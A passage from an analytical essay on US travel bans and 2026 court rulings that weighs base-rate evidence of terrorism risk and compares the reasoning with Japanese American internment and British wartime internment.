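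The Supreme Court upheld a revised version of Trump's first-term ban in 2018, as TRT World's *Trump announces new travel ban on over a dozen countries* notes. But in June 2026 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down rules that had frozen applications for work permits, green cards and citizenship by nationals of the 39 countries. The Financial Express' *Big win for Green Card applicants targeted by Trump’s travel, visa ban* (2026) reports that the judge found these applicants had filed their papers, given their fingerprints and attended their interviews. The government had individual evidence about them and had stopped using it. The judge also called the national security reasons a pretext. Mondaq's *Federal Courts Vacate USCIS Policy Pausing Immigration Benefits* (2026) explains that the ruling covered only these applications and left the entry ban in place.

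In August another judge struck down a separate freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries, partly because it discriminated by nationality. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country* confirmed in September that the entry ban was still in effect, and The Rio Times' *US Entry Ban on Mali Explained* (2026) reported at the end of October that it still applied to Malians.

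### How dangerous the banned nationalities are

Critics rely heavily on base rates. According to the Cato Institute, terrorists from the 12 countries in the first full ban killed one person on American soil from 1975 to 2024, when a Sudanese man attacked a Tennessee church in 2017. That makes the annual chance of being killed by a terrorist from one of these countries about 1 in 13.9 billion.

This figure measures the danger to an American, not the share of travellers who are hostile. Suppose a small country sends 1,000 visitors a year and ten of them each kill somebody. The annual risk to each of 330 million Americans would be only 1 in 33 million, but 1% of the visitors would be murderers. To find the base rate, researchers would have to divide the number of attackers by the number of people admitted. With a single killer in fifty years, that rate would still be tiny.

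The past may also be a poor guide to rare disasters. The Cato Institute counts 3,046 people killed by foreign-born terrorists since 1975, and about 97.8% of them died on September 11. A similar count in the summer of 2001 would have made the danger look very small. But that attack fits these bans poorly, because they do not cover Saudi Arabia, Kahtani's country. They do not cover Egypt either, although Trump announced the first ban shortly after an Egyptian visitor attacked a Jewish group in Colorado.

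Supporters can point to a more recent case, the shooting of two National Guard members in Washington in November 2025. Prosecutors charged an Afghan who had come to the country in 2021, and the government expanded the ban the following month. One case can show that the base rate is above zero, but it is weak evidence of how high the rate is. Afghanistan was also already on the list, and a ban on new arrivals does not affect people who came four years earlier.

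### Reading the absence of sabotage

By February 1942 Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, and DeWitt treated this as a sign that they were waiting to strike together. But a harmless population commits no sabotage, so its absence is at least as likely if people are harmless as if they are plotting, and can't be evidence of a plot. DeWitt would surely have counted sabotage as evidence of a plot, so he should have counted its absence as evidence against one. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a plot, and a plot had a 50% chance of leading to sabotage within ten weeks. After ten weeks without sabotage, the chance of a plot should have fallen to about 5%.

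The absence of sabotage and espionage after the removal is much harder to interpret. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians found no documented act of either by anyone of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast. Defenders of the camps can say that internment prevented such acts, and critics can say that there was never anything to prevent. Either explanation would lead us to expect no such acts after internment, so their absence doesn't support one over the other.

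People who were free to act provide better evidence. None of the more than 6,000 people released against the board's advice committed any known sabotage or espionage. If 3% had been active agents, there would have been about 180. By a standard calculation, finding no cases among 6,000 people makes a true rate above 1 in 2,000 unlikely. But the calculation leaves out any spy who escaped notice, and these people lived inland late in the war, with less to attack than on the coast.

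Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a similar argument about the entry bans: if poor information from these countries were a serious danger, there should have been more attacks during the decades when their citizens could enter. This is reasonable evidence, because would-be attackers had the opportunity, but it is weaker than it seems. Officials were screening visa applicants throughout, and some of the countries have since had coups or wars. A period without attacks after a ban will be as hard to interpret as the quiet after the wartime removal.

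Whether officials made the right decision depends on what they knew at the time, not only on who was in fact hostile. A sound decision based on good evidence can still turn away a harmless stranger, and ignoring good evidence is a bad decision even if no attack follows. In 1942, U.S. officials had Ringle's report, and both the FBI and naval intelligence had advised that watching suspicious individuals or reviewing their cases would be enough. In 1940, the British had tribunal files on nearly everyone they arrested, but they faced an enemy army across the Channel and had perhaps only weeks to prepare.
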